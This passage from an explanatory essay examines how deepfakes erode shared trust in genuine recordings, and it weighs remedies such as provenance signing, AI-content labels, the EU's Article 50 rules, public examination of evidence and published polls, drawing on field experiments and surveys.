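Published cases overrepresent loud disputes, because a genuine video that everyone accepts is not news. Even in a loud dispute, the doubters may be few. The six-finger post had five million views. If one view in 500 had led to a sceptical comment, there would have been 10,000 sceptical comments, more than anyone would read. The thread would have looked much the same if one viewer in five had been sceptical.

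Reporters who judge public opinion from such threads can exaggerate doubt, as Harris's imagined newspaper exaggerated belief in election fraud. According to Chowdhury's headline, three videos "couldn't settle the debate". A reader who had never doubted that Netanyahu was alive could learn from it that other people did, but not how many.

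## What would restore shared knowledge as well as individual accuracy?

Suppose every resident of the town with the bribed official secretly installs a perfect detection app, which confirms that the recording is genuine. They all now believe the evidence, but they may still stay away from the council hall, because each has seen only her own result and may think her neighbours still dismiss the recording.

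Like the app, most remedies that researchers have tested reach people one at a time, with a warning about fakes, a fact-check or a balanced article. The researchers then measure each person's own beliefs. A remedy can make those beliefs more accurate without reducing higher-order distrust. To fill the hall, it must also change what residents expect of each other, which is easier if they can see each other receive the remedy.

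### The same programme, in private and in public

The most direct field evidence that publicity matters comes from *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?* (Arias, 2019), a study that did not involve AI. In 2013, Arias worked with UNESCO on a 57-minute audio soap opera about a loving husband who gradually becomes violent. It was made for San Bartolomé Quialana, a village of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico. The loudspeaker on the town hall broadcast it one Saturday evening, but the slopes kept the sound from reaching part of the village.

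This created four groups, with 340 people in total. Outside the loudspeaker's range, a random selection of households received a CD to play at home, and the rest received nothing. Staff presented the CD as an exclusive preview so that listeners wouldn't assume their neighbours had it too. Within range, all households could hear the broadcast, and a random selection also received an invitation to listen together in the cafeteria by the town hall.

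The table shows how three groups' answers differed from those of people who received nothing. The first two rows are in standard deviations.

| Answer, a few days later | CD at home | Loudspeaker | Invited to listen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence against women happens here | −0.10 | +0.42 | +0.29 |
| The community sees it as a serious problem | −0.14 | +0.43 | +0.63 |
| Signed a petition for a support group | −3 points | +1 point | +16 points |

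None of the CD's effects was statistically significant. The loudspeaker's effect on the petition was not significant either, and the invitation's effect in the first row narrowly missed significance. The second row measures a higher-order belief, which rose only where people could tell that others were listening. The script included lines such as "citizens of Quialana believe that beating women is wrong", so CD listeners heard a claim about their neighbours' beliefs, but it did not detectably change what they thought those neighbours believed.

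The experiment has several weaknesses. The CD group had only 59 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The loudspeaker's reach depended on terrain rather than random assignment, although households in the two areas were similar in other respects. Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the cafeteria, and those that did could discuss the programme afterwards. Also, no one had reason to think the broadcast was fake.

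Publicity also had an unwelcome effect. People invited to listen together were more pessimistic about future violence than those who received the CD, perhaps because they had learned how common violence was.

Elizabeth Levy Paluck found a similar split in Rwanda, where a year-long radio soap opera about prejudice changed listeners' behaviour and their perception of social norms but hardly changed their personal beliefs. Her comparison group heard a soap opera about health, rather than the same programme in private, so the result is better evidence that perceived norms matter than that publicity does.

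### Signing genuine recordings

Provenance signing attaches a cryptographic record to a file, showing where it came from and whether anyone changed it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA.

1. The camera calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the footage. It stores the fingerprint in a record with details such as the device and the time.
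2. The camera signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only someone with the secret key can produce it.
3. Editing software that supports the standard adds a signed entry describing each change.
4. The viewer's app or platform checks that the signature is valid, that the file matches its fingerprint and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. The viewer usually sees only a small mark that opens the record. On an app that doesn't support the standard, she sees nothing.

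A valid signature shows who vouches for the file and that nobody has secretly changed it since. It doesn't show that the scene was real, since someone could stage a bribe or point a signing camera at a screen. Taking a screenshot is also enough to remove the signed record, as Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) note in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. WhatsApp strips such data by default, so a bribe recording passed from phone to phone would probably arrive unsigned.

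*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* models what happens to unsigned recordings as signing spreads. Let f be the share of clips that are fake and c the share of genuine clips that carry a signature, which fakers can't forge. A detector catches a share h of the fakes and wrongly flags a share e of the genuine clips. For an unsigned clip that the detector doesn't flag,

chance that it is genuine = (1 − f)(1 − c)(1 − e) / ((1 − f)(1 − c)(1 − e) + f(1 − h))

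The table assumes that 30% of clips are fake and that the detector wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones.

| Genuine clips that are signed | Unsigned clip, detector catches 90% of fakes | Unsigned clip, detector catches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 88% |
| Half | 92% | 79% |
| 90% | 69% | 42% |

The liar's dividend in this model is the doubt that remains about a genuine clip. It falls to zero for a signed clip, because viewers know it is genuine. For an unsigned clip, it grows from 4 to 31 percentage points with the better detector, because most genuine clips now carry a signature and a missing one makes a clip more suspect. Average credibility across all genuine clips rises slightly, from 96% to 97%, but it falls sharply for the tenth that remain unsigned.

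*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats this loss as a useful incentive, since anyone who wants people to believe a recording will sign it. That works for a political campaign with a professional film crew. But a witness with an old phone may have no way to sign a recording, and a witness who fears the official may not want a record that could identify her device. If the witness with the old phone explains that it can't sign, that helps little, because a faker can say the same. She can offer the phone for examination, but that takes time and reveals who she is.

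Signing can reduce first-order distrust of signed clips, and it can reduce direct deception if viewers learn to be wary of unsigned ones. It reduces higher-order distrust only if each viewer expects the others to notice the mark and trust the signer. Nobody appears to have tested whether signing has this effect. *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever* (Wihbey, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that a certificate of authenticity is worthless to people who distrust the certifier or no longer care whether content is authentic.

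### Labelling what AI made

Labels do the opposite and mark the synthetic material. They raise a question like the one about unsigned clips, which is whether people treat everything without a label as genuine.

In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with genuine photographs and six with AI images (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*). One group saw no labels. For the others, three of the AI images were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the events had happened on a scale from 0 to 1.

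Both labels lowered the ratings of labelled images by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. Ratings of unlabelled images rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The increase was 0.024 for genuine photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, but only the first was statistically significant. Higher ratings for genuine photographs are welcome because they reduce first-order distrust. Higher ratings for unlabelled fakes would be harmful, and the study was too small to settle whether labels cause them. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, also found that unlabelled content seemed more authentic once people had seen labels on other content.

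Labels work less well when people have to judge claims instead of images, because an AI image can illustrate a true story and a genuine photograph can carry a false caption. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States news posts that paired true and false claims with AI images and genuine photographs. Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time with labels and 82.1% without. But labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI images and more willing to believe false claims with genuine photographs. Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones.

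People may doubt a labelling system even when it is perfect. In one group, every AI image was labelled and every label was correct, yet 67.3% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images. The question was leading, so the true figure may be lower. Most participants also expected users to lose trust in labels if they discovered mistakes. Few studies in this area measure what people expect of each other, although this result concerns trust in labels, not belief in the posts.

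In a related experiment, *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) paired the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. Many of the 2,870 British participants thought the real photograph was AI-made. Participants who thought their image was AI-made rated the outlet's quality about 10 percentage points lower, even when the photograph was real. People who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to suspect its pictures, so the suspicion may not have caused the whole difference.

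Labels affect persuasion less than they affect perceived accuracy. In an experiment on a representative sample of British adults, labels made an article seem less accurate but had few wider effects (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). In a study of 1,601 Americans, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026).

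### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains two main duties that concern fakes.

- Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can detect.
- Organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose this clearly, no later than the viewer's first exposure, and the viewer must not need any special tool to notice. Satire and art need only a less intrusive disclosure.

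The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. Both duties now apply, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but it is too early to measure their effect.

The rules exempt people who make deepfakes in a private capacity, so the official's friends could post the loan clip without a label if they did it as a favour rather than professionally. Material from before August 2026 needs no label either. A missing label in the EU is therefore weak evidence that a clip is genuine. Article 50 also does not require anyone to sign genuine recordings.

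Other countries have gone further in some respects. Since February 2026, India has required platforms to attach permanent provenance markers to synthetic material and prevent their removal. China's 2025 rules also penalise people who label human-made content as AI-generated, a false claim that helps liars dismiss genuine evidence.

### Checks that everyone can follow

Signatures and labels depend on systems that most people can't inspect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that public legitimacy requires a check that non-experts can perform, and uses Brazil's voting machines as an example. Each machine prints its totals when voting ends, and party representatives photograph the printouts. Outside researchers test the machines for security flaws. But voters never see a paper record of their own vote, and the losing side contested the 2022 presidential result without evidence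 that any court accepted. According to the paper, the lack of this record gave the dispute a focus.

We can't conclude from one country that a paper slip would have prevented the dispute. Georgia counted its paper ballots by hand after the 2020 American election, and claims of fraud continued there, so a check that anyone can follow isn't sufficient for trust, though it may be necessary.

The town could examine the bribe recording in public. The person who filmed it, if willing, could bring the original phone, and residents who know the office could identify its furniture and the official's voice. A forensic report posted to each household might persuade as many people, but a public examination would also let them see their neighbours' reactions, as the listeners in the Quialana cafeteria could.

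The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. A fact-check erased the small benefit that American politicians gained from a false denial, but participants read it alone, so the result shows only that adjudication can correct first-order beliefs. The Quialana study suggests that a public event can change higher-order beliefs, but it involved no dispute about authenticity. No experiment has yet combined a fact-check with a public event.

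### Publishing what people believe

The most direct remedy for higher-order distrust is to tell people what others think. Party supporters who privately learned their opponents' real views became less willing to break democratic norms. Private information was enough in that case because each person could change her own attitude without waiting for anyone else. But a resident deciding whether to attend the meeting also needs to know that her neighbours have seen the figure.

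The town could therefore post a poll on the council's door showing that 80% accept the recording. The poll must also be credible, since the CD in Quialana described the villagers' beliefs without proof. Respondents who answer out of party loyalty can distort the results, and a fabricated poll could do as much harm as a fabricated clip.

If an accurate poll shows that most of the town hesitates to accept the recording, as about half of the Sudanese viewers of Hemedti's video did, publishing the figure won't fill the hall. The remedy then has to start with the evidence.

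Residents could avoid some of these problems with a conditional pledge. Each agrees to attend only if half the town signs up, and a trusted person keeps the names secret until that happens. Residents then don't risk facing the official alone or have to guess how many neighbours believe the recording, because they know how many are willing to act. The pledge doesn't make anyone's belief more accurate, so it could draw just as many people if the recording were fake.

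### When groups trust different verifiers

All these remedies work better when people trust the same institutions. The table lists what each remedy can repair and what is likely to go wrong without that shared trust.

| Remedy | What it can repair | How it fails when trust is divided |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Deception; first-order distrust of signed clips | Each side recognises only its own signers and takes other clips for fakes |
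| Labels | Deception by labelled fakes | One side sees the label as censorship, or attaches false labels to genuine clips |
| Public examination | Potentially all three harms | Rival panels reach opposite verdicts, and the disagreement becomes public |
| Published beliefs | Higher-order distrust | Each side dismisses the other's poll |

X users put a false label on a genuine clip when they attached the mistaken Community Note to Netanyahu's outdoor video.

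Suppose 45% of the town trusts only the local newspaper, 45% trusts only a radio station friendly to the official, and the rest trust neither. If residents rely entirely on these two, and only the newspaper vouches for the recording, at most 45% will accept it. The protest needs half the town to take part, so it fails even if everyone knows exactly who believes what. If the newspaper and the station examine the recording together and announce the same verdict, up to 90% will accept it.

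The joint announcement can work even if neither audience trusts the other's source. A newspaper reader who thinks the station is usually dishonest can still know that its listeners believe it, which is all she needs to expect them at the meeting. Getting the station to take part is the difficulty, since it would have to say in public that its friend took a bribe.
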